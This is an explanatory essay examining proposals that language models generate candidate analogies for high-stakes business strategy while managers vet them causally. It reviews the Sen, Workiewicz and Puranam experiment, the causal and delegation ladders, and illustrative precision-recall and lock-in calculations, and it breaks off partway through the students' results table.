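# AI suggestions and human causal checking in high-stakes strategic decisions

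## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

A strategic decision is a choice with large, hard-to-reverse consequences, made with little data and slow feedback. Examples include whether to enter a market, buy a company, or change how a business earns its money. People facing such choices often reason by analogy. They compare a case they know (the source) with the new problem (the target) and carry over what worked. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such comparisons in seconds and in almost any quantity. This has led to a proposal that the model list many candidate analogies or options, and that a person check which of them would hold causally in the case at hand and then decide.

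The proposal comes mainly from strategy scholars, business-school researchers who study how firms choose what to do. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) state it most directly in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* They propose using language models to retrieve a broad set of analogies and leaving managers to work out which ones fit. In their experiment, students and models worked separately, so the case for combining people and models is an inference. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the journal issue containing the experiment, proposes nearly the same division for moves that a firm has never made but others have, such as switching to a platform business or entering a country with unfamiliar regulation. For these decisions, AI brings up analogies and outside evidence, and people judge whether a comparison is relevant, whether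 its lesson transfers, and how much risk to accept.

Sen and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different decisions. When missing a good idea does more harm than pursuing a bad one, as in a fast-moving crisis, they would rely on the model's breadth. For a major investment or a change of direction that a firm cannot undo, they want human filtering to dominate. They also mention an alternative in which the person and the model each find and work through analogies independently, with a comparison only at the end. They say firms may want to do this to preserve people's own skill at thinking of analogies.

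### Why strategists reason by analogy

A strategy is a bundle of choices that affect one another, and the number of possible bundles grows quickly with the number of choices. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes a simulation in which every detailed choice has two options. Three policies with three detailed choices each give 2⁹ = 512 possible positions, and the payoff from any one choice may depend on several others. With realistic numbers, no management team can deduce the best position from first principles. Managers can improve one choice at a time, but this can leave the firm stuck on a local peak, a position that no single change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Analogy gives them a better place to start, as they borrow broad policies from a setting where those policies worked and then adjust the details.

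Charles Lazarus founded Toys "R" Us on an explicit comparison with supermarkets, which combined a huge selection with low prices and high volume. Thomas Stemberg later asked whether he could create a Toys "R" Us for office supplies, and founded Staples. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, concede that most logicians regard analogy as a weak and unreliable form of argument, but think it pointless to tell executives to stop using it. Analogies are concrete, quick to communicate and usable without a complete theory of the situation. Carroll and Sørensen compare the executive to a judge, who has to rule before anyone has worked out the full theory of the case.

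Success stories also make reasoning by analogy look more reliable than it is. As Sen and colleagues point out, famous analogies may be the visible survivors among many that misfired. One that misfired came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its executives looked for markets resembling natural gas, with fragmented demand, opaque pricing and costly distribution systems, and chose to trade broadband capacity. According to Gavetti and colleagues, the technology was unproven, the telecom companies that dominated the market resented the newcomer, and bandwidth did not suit the standard contracts that had made gas trading efficient. Enron's fairly long checklist of similarities left out the things on which the trading business depended.

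People can also be swayed by similarities they haven't noticed. Gavetti and colleagues describe an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published in 1981. He gave students of international conflict at Stanford a made-up crisis, in which an aggressive neighbour threatens a small democracy, and asked them to recommend a policy. Some read a version that hinted at the Second World War, with a president from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and refugees fleeing in boxcars. Others read a version that hinted at Vietnam, with a president from Texas and refugees in small boats. The first group was significantly more likely to recommend using force against the aggressor. Yet when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war, the two groups gave the same answers. This matters for any plan that relies on people to catch bad analogies, because trivial cues swayed well-educated people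 in their own field.

In the simulation, managers with experience of more industries did steadily better, but only if they understood which features separate similar industries from different ones. A language model can easily supply such breadth. If the result carries over, the added breadth helps only when the person using the model knows which features matter.

### Kodak and Blockbuster

Sen and colleagues illustrate the danger with two famous failures. One was Kodak's. The company sold cameras at a low margin and made its money on film, much as a razor company sells a cheap handle and profits from the blades. Its executives, they write, then mistakenly treated digital images as analogous to film. The objection to that analogy is causal. A digital camera still takes pictures, but its owner buys no film, so camera sales no longer lead to film profits.

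The historical evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. Sen and colleagues cite Tripsas and Gavetti's *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000) for it, but that paper is a case study of Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras. Polaroid fits the lesson better. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Polaroid's senior managers were so attached to the razor-and-blade model that they overruled colleagues who saw digital cameras as the future.

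Kodak did a good deal more than that. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, interviewed 27 of the company's decision-makers and worked through its archives. They found that Kodak's forecasters, as early as 1978, expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. The company invested heavily and held the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s. Vinokurova and Kapoor call inertia an incomplete and inaccurate explanation of the failure. They point to leaders who wanted digital products to match film's profits, to deep uncertainty about what customers would buy and when, and to a film business that went on growing through the years when digital ventures were losing their sponsors' patience. The history they published later, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), again stresses high expectations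 under uncertainty. One can still see something of a misapplied analogy in the wish for digital photography to pay like film, but it is one strand of a long story. (Kodak did not copy the model from Gillette either, as Sen and colleagues have it. George Eastman developed it first, and Gillette's razors later gave it its popular name.)

The second case is Blockbuster, the video-rental chain. According to Sen and colleagues, it saw Netflix's business model as analogous to its own DVD distribution system, and therefore as redundant. They cite no study of Blockbuster for this claim, so the case is best taken as an illustration. Kodak supposedly used a bad analogy to carry a plan into a new setting, whereas Blockbuster supposedly used one to dismiss a threat.

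### Retrieval, mapping and matching

Surface similarity is likeness in visible features such as industry, product or wording. Structural similarity is likeness in the pattern of cause and effect. Two cases can easily have one without the other. Levitt (2025), in *Tapping Into the Incomparable Power of a Good Analogy*, tells of a former business student at a ride-hailing company who wanted to know why a single firm tended to dominate wheelchair transport in most cities. He found the answer in Cemex, a Mexican cement company with no visible resemblance to a wheelchair transport firm. Both businesses need a large early investment in special equipment, and both have a limited reach, because cement is expensive to move and an adapted van holds few passengers. Whoever invests first therefore tends to keep the market. The phrase "Uber of dog-walking", used for the pet-care site Rover, shows how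 surface similarity can mislead. A group of Australian executives took it to mean dog-walkers on demand, but customers have to book ahead, and the real likeness is in the gig work.

Sen and colleagues express the distinction with networks, in which nodes are the things that matter in a business situation and links are the causal connections between them. Two situations have surface similarity when their nodes overlap and structural similarity when their patterns of links overlap. A manager facing a new problem has only an imperfect sketch of its true network. A source is useful when it supplies a network closer to the true one than the manager's sketch.

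Using an analogy takes three steps. Retrieval is bringing candidate sources to mind. Mapping is working out how the parts and causal relations of one source correspond to those of the target. Matching is choosing, among several sources, the one whose causal structure fits best. Sen and colleagues illustrate all three steps with a medium-sized drone maker that has always sold its drones outright. It is considering a service in which clients would pay for each hour flown and the maker would own and maintain the drones.

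The source most likely to come to mind is razor-and-blade pricing, because it also involves a durable product and repeat payments. A less obvious one is the "power by the hour" scheme that Rolls-Royce pioneered for jet engines. As Sen and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer keeps ownership, earns in proportion to use, and carries operating risks that used to fall on the customer. Mapping means writing out the causal links and checking whether each one holds.

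| Causal link | Drone service | Razor and blade | Power by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use brings the maker more revenue | Yes, through hours flown | Yes, through blade sales | Yes, through hours flown |
| Faster wear raises the maker's profit | No, the maker pays for parts | Yes, worn blades mean new sales | No, the maker pays for parts |
| A breakdown interrupts the maker's income | Yes | No, the customer buys a replacement | Yes |
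| A cheap durable product creates buyers for a profitable refill | No, the client buys neither | Yes | No |

The first row makes the razor analogy appealing, but the second rules it out because wear has opposite effects on profit in the two businesses. A drone maker that followed the razor model would set a low hourly price and expect to make its money on spare parts, but it would be paying for those parts itself. The jet-engine scheme agrees with the drone service in every row, so it is the better match. Someone who thought of the razor first and was satisfied with it would never have made the comparison.

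Even the winning suggestion needs causal vetting, which means checking whether the mechanism behind it would operate in the case at hand. Carroll and Sørensen's procedure is to break the analogy into premises, list the differences as well as the similarities, and then look past the feature-by-feature likenesses (which they call horizontal relations) to the causal relations inside each case (vertical relations). Their example is the job-review site Glassdoor, whose founders pitched it to investors as Tripadvisor for jobs. Carroll and Sørensen list six similarities, among them free access, content from users, and income from advertising and referrals. They also list three differences. Glassdoor serves job-seekers instead of tourists, which may not matter much. A bad job does more harm than a bad hotel, so readers may be slower to trust a stranger's opinion. And employees may be reluctant to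 describe bad experiences in public, which would leave the site without useful reviews.

Nobody could settle that last point before the site existed. Carroll and Sørensen advise falling back on background knowledge, distrusting the judgment of whoever is proposing the analogy, and bringing in a disinterested expert or running a survey or small experiment. The person's job of checking causes is hard, and much of the evidence it needs may arrive only after the decision.

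### Precision, recall and two tests of a partnership

Precision and recall measure how well a person or machine sorts good candidates from bad. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are valid, and recall is the share of valid candidates that are found.

Suppose a problem has 20 available analogies, 5 of which are valid. A manager working alone thinks of 2, both valid. The manager's precision is 2 out of 2, or 100%, and recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%. A model suggests 15, including all 5 valid ones, so its precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. Sen and colleagues found roughly this kind of contrast between their students and most of their models. Under the proposal, the manager screens the model's suggestions, comparing them and discarding most. If the manager keeps 4 of the 5 valid analogies and 1 of the 10 invalid ones, precision and recall are both 80%, a better balance than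 either the manager or the model had alone.

That result depends on how many bad analogies the manager rejects. If the manager accepts 6 of the 10, recall stays at 80% but precision drops to 40%, and most of what the manager now believes is wrong. The manager's perfect score when working alone is almost no help in predicting how they would treat ten plausible bad analogies written by somebody else, because it came from only two ideas, both of which the manager chose.

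A partnership between a person and an AI can also count as a success by either of two standards. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a manager picks the right option in 50% of cases, a model in 70%, and the two together in 65%. This is augmentation, because the manager gains 15 points, but not complementarity, because the model is more accurate alone. On accuracy alone, the firm would do better to leave the manager out. Many studies compare only people with AI and people without it, so they cannot distinguish augmentation from complementarity.

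Evidence is therefore needed on two questions. The first is whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. The second is whether people keep rejecting bad suggestions when a machine supplies many fluent ones, or slip into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sen and colleagues tested neither, and they propose the second as the next step for research.

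## Why dividing the work could help, and when it could not

The proposal assumes that finding analogies and judging them are different jobs, and that a machine can be good at the first while people remain better at the second. Csaszar and colleagues give the most detailed reasoning for this. Their "causal ladder" ranks strategic tasks by the depth of causal reasoning each requires, and a separate "delegation ladder" ranks how much authority a firm gives the machine.

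### The causal ladder

The causal ladder of Csaszar and colleagues has four levels of strategy. It extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three levels: observing that two things go together, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

Level 1 is forecasting. For example, a firm that expects its sales to grow can hire more people without knowing why sales are growing. AI finds the patterns and makes the forecast, and people decide which outcomes matter and what to do about them.

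At level 2 the firm wants to know what a familiar action will cause. Suppose analysts at the delivery company DoorDash notice that customers with discount coupons order more. If many of these customers would have ordered anyway, only a narrow group is worth targeting with coupons. AI can help estimate such effects from experiments and past data. People set the objective and judge whether the assumptions behind the estimate are plausible.

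The list-and-check proposal belongs to Level 3, which covers moves that are new to the firm but not to others. Apple, for example, had done well by designing its own chips for phones and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops. AI supplies such analogies, and people judge whether they apply to the new case.

Level 4 means building a new causal model, as Sam Walton did with Walmart's geographic layout or Steve Jobs with the Macintosh. AI can recombine ideas and reveal hidden assumptions, but Csaszar and colleagues leave framing the problem to people. Most of the data needed to test such a model don't exist until someone pays to put it into practice.

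The ladder is a classification, not evidence that people and machines have the strengths it assigns them. The contrast in precision and recall that Sen and colleagues found between students and most models gives level 3 some support. The clean handover from machine to person is harder to defend. In *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays in the same journal issue, Mari Sako of Oxford argues that strategy starts with framing the problem, and that a search comes too late if nobody has framed it well. If the drone maker from the earlier example asked how to price an hour of flying, it would get a list of pricing schemes. If it asked who should bear the cost of a breakdown, it might get insurers and leasing companies instead. The person therefore shapes the list before checking it, and if the question is badly framed, the list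 may contain nothing worth accepting.

### The delegation ladder

Csaszar and colleagues describe four tiers of delegation to AI, modelled on a strategist's career. At the first, AI works like an analyst, scanning markets and summarising what competitors are doing. At the second, it works like an associate, proposing options within a frame that people have set, and people still decide. At the third, it works like a unit manager, making recurring decisions itself under budgets and rules, such as changing prices when a rival does. At the fourth, it would act as chief executive, proposing or carrying out acquisitions and changes of business model. The list-and-check proposal keeps AI at the associate's tier.

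Four conditions govern how far up a task can go:

- Verifiability: somebody can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly.
- Bounded downside: budgets, safeguards or the chance to reverse course limit the damage from errors.
- Specifiable objective: the firm can state what a good result is in a way that resists gaming. This is harder than it sounds because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.
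- Accountability: the firm can assign responsibility and audit what the system did.

Routine price changes meet these conditions fairly well. The drone maker's switch from selling drones to selling flying hours does badly on at least the first two. The firm makes the switch once, the results take years to arrive, and many things besides the choice of analogy will affect them.

If nobody can score strategic decisions well enough to trust a machine with them, it is hard to see how anyone could score the manager's vetting either. Weak verification is a good reason to withhold authority from the model, but it doesn't show that the manager is good at filtering the model's suggestions. A firm may still want a person in charge so that somebody answers for the result. Aaron Chatterji, a strategy scholar who was also OpenAI's chief economist when his essay appeared, expects human accountability to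 keep people involved even where AI can do much of the work.

### Prediction, theory and measured results

On the causal ladder, AI moves further into strategy as it gets better at causal reasoning, while on the delegation ladder it needs only proven results to do so, however it arrives at them. Csaszar and colleagues keep both ladders because they don't know which assumption is right.

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue for putting causal reasoning first in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that a language model learns statistical associations from past writing, about 13 trillion tokens (roughly, words) for the models of early 2024. A child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in its first five years, far too few to account for everything it can then say. Felin and Holweg take this as a sign that people form theories that go beyond their data. A theory also helps people choose which experiment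 to run next, and the experiment produces new data.

Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge often begins with a belief that is stronger than the evidence justifies. This conflicts with the usual view of rationality, in which the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it, a match they call data-belief symmetry. Their example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that people couldn't either. Otto Lilienthal died in a flying attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The Wrights studied birds too, but they looked at how birds position their wings when banking and turning. They split flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures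 for lift were too high.

LeConte and the Wrights both drew on birds, but LeConte considered their weight while the Wrights studied how they turn. Anyone asking for analogies to a flying machine would have got birds at once, but that would not have settled which side was right. This illustrates why the causal work might matter more than the retrieval.

Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they hand-picked the case of the Wright brothers, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. This difficulty matters for vetting because the proposal needs a manager who will drop an attractive idea when its mechanism fails, whereas the Wrights held on to an idea that respected scientists had dismissed. Later language models have also solved many new problems, which contradicts the paper's broadest claim, that a language model cannot do so. The narrower claim,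 that past data are a poor guide to rare and unprecedented decisions, could still be right. Even for those decisions, Felin and Holweg allow that AI might serve as a sparring partner, and they expect people and machines to divide the work.

In the debate, Felin imagines a language model trained on every scientific text up to 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the earth goes round the sun. Its answer would be that Galileo was wrong. Researchers in Zurich have since built models that learn only from texts written before a cutoff date, such as 1913. Felin says these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time, though his essay gives no test results. His better evidence is a 2025 study of venture capitalists by Bonelli. Investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools moved towards start-ups that resembled past successes, and became less likely to back the unusual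 companies that turned into rare, major wins. But those investors were using the tools to predict winners, whereas the proposal uses a model to lengthen the list of options, which could have the opposite effect.

Csaszar, giving his own view in the same debate, replies that people also learn only from the past, and that a machine needn't work as a person does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Programs for chess and Go combine a fairly rough judgment of each position with a search through enormous numbers of moves, and a system for strategy might likewise make up for mediocre judgment by searching through many more options. But chess has a clear signal, winning or losing, and Csaszar accepts that strategy doesn't have one yet. He wants researchers to build one from forecasting tasks, expert comparisons of plans and tests of causal reasoning.

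Karim Lakhani of Harvard objects to comparing the machine with a perfect causal reasoner. He argues that it should be compared with a fallible expert, because executives mostly work by rules of thumb and with incomplete information. He cites a German study of dental X-rays in which experienced dentists had roughly 31% false positives and 49% false negatives. His objection is fair, but it also applies to the human checker. A person with similar error rates would let through many of the machine's bad suggestions.

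For now, the two camps recommend much the same thing. Csaszar would keep human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak, and he warns that fluent AI output can lead people to make critical decisions without thinking them through. The camps disagree about how long people should keep the causal work, which on Felin's view is permanently and on Csaszar's is until someone can measure the results well enough to hand it over to AI.

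### What a false analogy costs

An article from the Rotman School of Management names the cost of investigation as one difference between AI and human strategists, since a machine can work through countless scenarios at little expense. AI can therefore produce long lists of candidates inexpensively, but the harm comes later, when bad candidates get past the person checking them. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

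Suppose a model lists 20 candidate analogies, 4 valid and 16 invalid. A manager accepts 80% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, which on average leaves 3.2 valid and 1.6 invalid, a precision of 0.67. Working alone, the same manager comes up with an average of 1.2 valid analogies and 0.4 invalid ones, a precision of 0.75. Using the model therefore gives the manager many more valid analogies, at slightly lower precision.

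If each valid analogy accepted adds 1 point and each invalid one subtracts *c* points, the pair scores 3.2 − 1.6*c* and the manager alone scores 1.2 − 0.4*c*. The pair accepts 2 more valid analogies and 1.2 more invalid ones, so it scores higher only when *c* is below 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. If the manager defers to the model and accepts 40% of the invalid analogies, the pair accepts 6.4 of them, 6 more than the manager alone, and scores higher only when *c* is below 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

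| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Net value, *c* = 0.2 | Net value, *c* = 1 | Net value, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pair, careful checking | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.88 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Pair, deferential checking | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.92 | −3.2 | −9.6 |

When a false analogy wastes only an afternoon, *c* is small and the list is worth having even for a careless checker. When it leads to the purchase of the wrong company, *c* may be far above 3, and at that point even the manager's own analogies do more harm than good on average. (A deferential manager might also accept every valid analogy, but this raises the limit only from 0.33 to about 0.47.)

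The length of the list also matters. Suppose the model adds another 20 candidates, all of them invalid. A manager who still accepts 10% of invalid analogies now accepts 3.6 of the 36, and the limit on *c* falls from 1.67 to about 0.63. For the pair to do better than the manager alone at any value of *c*, the manager would have to accept no more than 2.5% of the original 16 invalid analogies. That is 0.4 invalid analogies, the same number the manager produces alone.

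These calculations also show that complementarity can hold over only a narrow range. A firm that acted on all 20 suggestions without checking would earn 4 − 16*c*. The careful pair beats both that firm and the manager alone when *c* is between about 0.06 and 1.67. With deferential checking, the range shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.33. A model that screened its own list would be harder for the pair to beat.

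### When the firm can act on only one

Adding up the value of every accepted analogy makes sense if the firm can try them all, as it might with cheap experiments. But the drone maker has to settle on one way of charging its clients, so further valid analogies add value only if they improve that choice.

If the manager picks at random from the accepted analogies, the pick is valid roughly two times in three with the model's list and about three times in four without it, provided the manager thought of any. The extra analogies then bring little or no benefit. A manager who could always recognise the best analogy would need only one valid analogy in the accepted set. With the list, if each of the 4 valid analogies has an independent 80% chance of surviving the check, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 99%. Without it, if each has a 30% chance of occurring to the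 manager, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. For a single large commitment, then, most of the list's value depends on how well the manager can rank the analogies that survive the check.

The manager's mistakes are probably related to the model's, though the calculation also treats them as unrelated. The surface similarity that makes the drone maker think of razor-and-blade pricing could also lead a model to suggest it. Suppose 4 of the 16 invalid analogies are tempting in this way and the manager accepts 70% of them, while still accepting only 10% of the other 12. Then 4 invalid analogies get through instead of 1.6, precision falls to 0.44, and the pair wins only when *c* is below about 0.56. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist in the debate, also warns that language models can produce plausible causal arguments that fail in new settings. A bad suggestion may therefore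 come with a persuasive causal explanation.

### Filtering a list or comparing two answers

In the sequential design considered so far, the model lists ideas and the person filters them. The person must decide alone which ideas to reject, and sees the model's ideas before forming any of their own. Sen and colleagues mention an alternative, an ensemble, in which the two work independently and compare their ideas only at the end.

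An ensemble needs a rule for combining the answers. A firm that fears missing a good idea can pursue anything that either the manager or the model endorses, but it will get many false analogies along with the valid ones. If the firm is more worried about a costly mistake, it can require both to agree. Continuing the illustration, suppose the model, judging its own candidates, endorses 90% of the valid analogies and 30% of the invalid ones. If its errors are independent of the manager's, both endorse 1.08 valid analogies and 0.12 invalid ones, a precision of 0.90. Requiring agreement earns less than careful filtering when mistakes cost little, but more once *c* rises above about 1.43. At *c* = 2 it earns 0.84, compared with 0.4 for the manager alone and nothing for the careful sequential pair.

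On these figures, requiring independent judgments to agree would serve the firm better for commitments that are hard to undo, which is where Sen and colleagues want human filtering to dominate. This advantage depends on the judgments being independent. If the model endorses every false analogy that the manager accepts, requiring agreement removes none of the 0.4 invalid ones and still loses some valid ones, so the firm does worse than it would with the manager alone at any value of *c*. Showing the manager the model's answer first would also make their judgments less independent, so the manager should at least write down some analogies before seeing it.

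Requiring agreement also discards the ideas on which people differ. Felin cites a 2025 study by Gius of venture competitions, in which disagreement among the judges predicted which start-ups would succeed. James Evans, a sociologist at Chicago, also wants to keep disagreement visible. He argues that commercial AI systems generate several perspectives internally, select one, and present it as a polished recommendation. In his team's experiments, people who received a single credible answer felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false, and they did better when AIs with opposing biases argued in front of them. The result suggests using an ensemble's disagreements to decide where to look harder, instead of dropping whatever fails to win both votes, although choosing a strategy is a different task from telling true from false.

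### Lock-in

The discussion so far concerns single decisions, but a firm also learns from its results over the years. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) studies what happens to that learning when AI makes the choices. In the paper's mathematical model, every firm in a market lets its own AI agent choose the firm's business model. Each agent has a fixed catalogue of business models, possibly trillions of them, a list of outcomes it can record, and a set of theories about which choices lead to which outcomes. In each period, the agent forecasts the results of its options, picks the one with the best forecast, and updates its beliefs from the outcome, which it observes only for the option it picked.

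Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market eventually settles into an approximately self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent makes the best available choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are nearly perfect for what the firm does. Forecasts about untried options can stay wrong indefinitely, because there are no results to check them against.

Two firms that decide how much to produce illustrate this. The more they produce together, the lower the price. Each firm initially expects a profit of 837 from restricting output to 22.5 units and 778 from producing 30. Both therefore restrict output, and each earns about 1,013, apart from some noise in the observed price. If one firm produced 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn 1,125. Neither discovers this, because every period's results confirm that restricting output is profitable. Both firms do well under this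 lock-in, but their customers pay higher prices because output is restricted.

From outside, a locked-in firm may look healthy. It can go on launching new products if its business model calls for them. What dries up is the adoption of new business models, and this can happen long before the agent has worked through its catalogue. A manager can restart the learning by adding a business model that the catalogue lacked, but may have good reason not to. Neshenko and Ryall derive a condition for when the search is worthwhile:

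η·δᵈ·(2ω − 1)·s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η·(1 − δᵈ)·V

The left side is the expected gain. It depends on the chance η that the search succeeds, the saving s per period, the chance ω that the market returns to its comfortable state afterwards, and the discount factor δ over the d periods this takes. The right side is the sum of the cost of searching K, the expected cost of disruption φ, and the part of the firm's current value V that it forgoes while the market resettles. With the illustrative values η = 0.5, δ = 0.9, d = 2, ω = 0.8, s = 10 and K + φ = 10, the left side is 24.3. For a firm with a current value of 100, the right side is 19.5, so it should search. For a firm with a value of 200, it is 29, so it should not. The better the AI has done, the weaker the case for searching. The formula may understate this effect, because it sets the loss from renewed competition equal to the hoped-for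 saving, while the accompanying text describes profits falling close to zero, which would be a much larger loss for a highly profitable firm.

The theorem covers full delegation, so it doesn't apply directly to a manager who checks a list. But the same mechanism can affect people. A manager who rejects an analogy seldom learns whether it would have worked, and may go on rejecting good ones with growing confidence. In the proposal, the person's main contribution is to reject bad candidates. Neshenko and Ryall instead rely on people to notice that the catalogue is incomplete and add to it, which they assume people can do and current AI cannot. They leave open whether this difference between people and AI will last, and some of the evidence they cite for it dates from 2017 and 2023.

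People may also check less over time. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that users who each pursue their own advantage can gradually reach a state where delegation dominates but some verification remains. They then stay in that state even as its benefits decline, because it is hard to leave.

To guard against lock-in, Neshenko and Ryall suggest letting AI update its choices frequently within the existing catalogue, while managers hold separate, less frequent reviews of whether the catalogue needs new kinds of business model. They propose persistent forecast errors as one trigger for these reviews. But forecasts are nearly perfect in a self-confirming equilibrium, so this trigger would not prompt a review when the firm was locked in, and reviews on fixed dates seem safer.

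## The experiment on matching analogies to business problems

How useful a list of analogies is depends on how often people accept the bad ones. Supporters of the list-and-check proposal take their figures on this mainly from one experiment. In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam gave business students and eight language models the same two stories and business problems, and recorded which story each used. They adapted the design from psychology experiments of the early 1980s, in which people rarely noticed a useful analogy but could often use it once somebody told them to look.

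### The radiation problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

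In Gick and Holyoak's (1980) *Analogical Problem Solving*, people read a military story before they tried the radiation problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive together. In one experiment, readers could look back at the story and knew that it might help, and 76% of them solved the radiation problem at least in part, against 8% of people who had read no story. A third group read a version in which the general divides his army to put on a parade visible to the whole country. The fortress, the roads and the description of the solution were nearly the same, but only 49% of this group solved the problem. The general's reason for dividing his army no longer resembled the doctor's reason for dividing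 the rays, so the causal similarity evidently helped.

Most people did not look for a similarity unless someone suggested it. In a later experiment, participants memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 solved the radiation problem. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 solved it, and probably only one of these had noticed the connection. Pedone et al. (2001) put the typical success rates across this work at about 10% without a story and 30% with one, with roughly another 50% of participants succeeding after a hint. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people make such connections unprompted much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look unlike each other.

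Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that describing what two analogous stories had in common helped people solve a new problem. People who did this often worked out the schema, which is psychologists' term for the general principle behind a story, stripped of its details. The better their version of the schema, the more likely they were to solve the problem. People who read a single story seldom worked out its schema, and giving them a diagram or a plain statement of the principle helped little.

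### Two stories and two problems

Sen and colleagues wanted to study matching. They describe the earlier experiments as having one story and one problem, which leaves nothing to choose between. This description omits the stories about the wine merchants and the twins, although Gick and Holyoak wrote those to be as unlike the radiation problem as possible. The new experiment has two stories and two problems, and each story fits only one problem.

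The first story is a version of Duncker's puzzle with the solution included. Dr Clarke, a cancer specialist, treats tumours with several beams from different angles. Sen and colleagues call this schema "split and converge". The schema fits the problem of a factory in a coastal city that needs a new way to bring in supplies because sea transport has become too expensive. An airport is not an option, and neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything alone. The matching solution is to send part of the supplies by road and part by rail, so that enough reaches the factory without overloading either route.

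In the second story, shipwrecked sailors say that dolphins nudged them towards an island. Marine biologists later discover that dolphins playfully nudge swimmers in every direction, and that only the sailors who happened to go the right way survived to tell their stories. The schema is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing a general conclusion from only the surviving cases. In the matching problem, a company tests a training programme on volunteers from its marketing department, who can quit at any time. Those who finish report an average productivity gain of 23%. The company then makes the training compulsory for all staff, and productivity falls by 8%. The students had to explain why. The intended answer is that the people for whom the training was a waste of time had never joined the pilot or had dropped out, so the 23% average excluded them.

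Each student had three minutes per story to read and summarise it, then six minutes to write down as many solutions as possible to one of the two problems. Half or so received a hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which. Sen and colleagues then recorded which story, if any, each student claimed to have used. They recruited 210 students from a strategy course at a business school in France, and kept 199 after dropping incomplete or rushed responses and two students who had pasted in answers from a language model. (The paper calls them undergraduates in one place and Master's students in another.)

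The models went through the same steps. Five were ordinary language models: GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini, were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each of the eight models tackled each of the two problems 16 times with a hint and 16 times without, for a total of 512 runs. Repeated runs of one model tend to resemble each other, so these runs are far less informative than answers from 512 different people. Sen and colleagues therefore advise caution about the models' error bars.

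### Scoring the answers

One measure, correctness, records whether an answer contained the right schema, wherever the idea came from. Sen and colleagues wrote out each schema as a chain of causal steps. GPT-5, which was not among the models taking part, scored the answers by comparing them with these chains using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. An answer scored higher if it contained more of the steps and had them in the right order. In the training problem, for example, "false generalization" counted for more when it came after "biased outcomes", because the bias leads to the generalisation. Answers above a medium threshold counted as correct, and stricter and looser thresholds gave broadly similar results.

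Sen and colleagues had coded the students' and GPT-4's answers by hand for an earlier version of the study. They report that GPT-5's scores matched this coding in 82% of cases for students and up to 93% for models. If the 82% refers to individual answers, the two methods disagreed about roughly 36 students, as many as solved the problems in total. Scoring answers on explicit causal steps may also favour models, which tend to write longer and tidier answers than students working under a time limit.

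The other measure is matching. Sen and colleagues compared the story that a person or model claimed to have used with the story that fits the problem. Using the right story counts as a true positive, and not using it counts as a false negative. Using the wrong story counts as a false positive, and not using it counts as a true negative.

### The students' results

The published paper gives the counts for students without a hint. The counts for students with a hint come from a preprint of the same study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), which covers the same 199 students.

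| Story | Hint | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | No | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 | 43% | 6% |
| Dolphin | No | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 22% |
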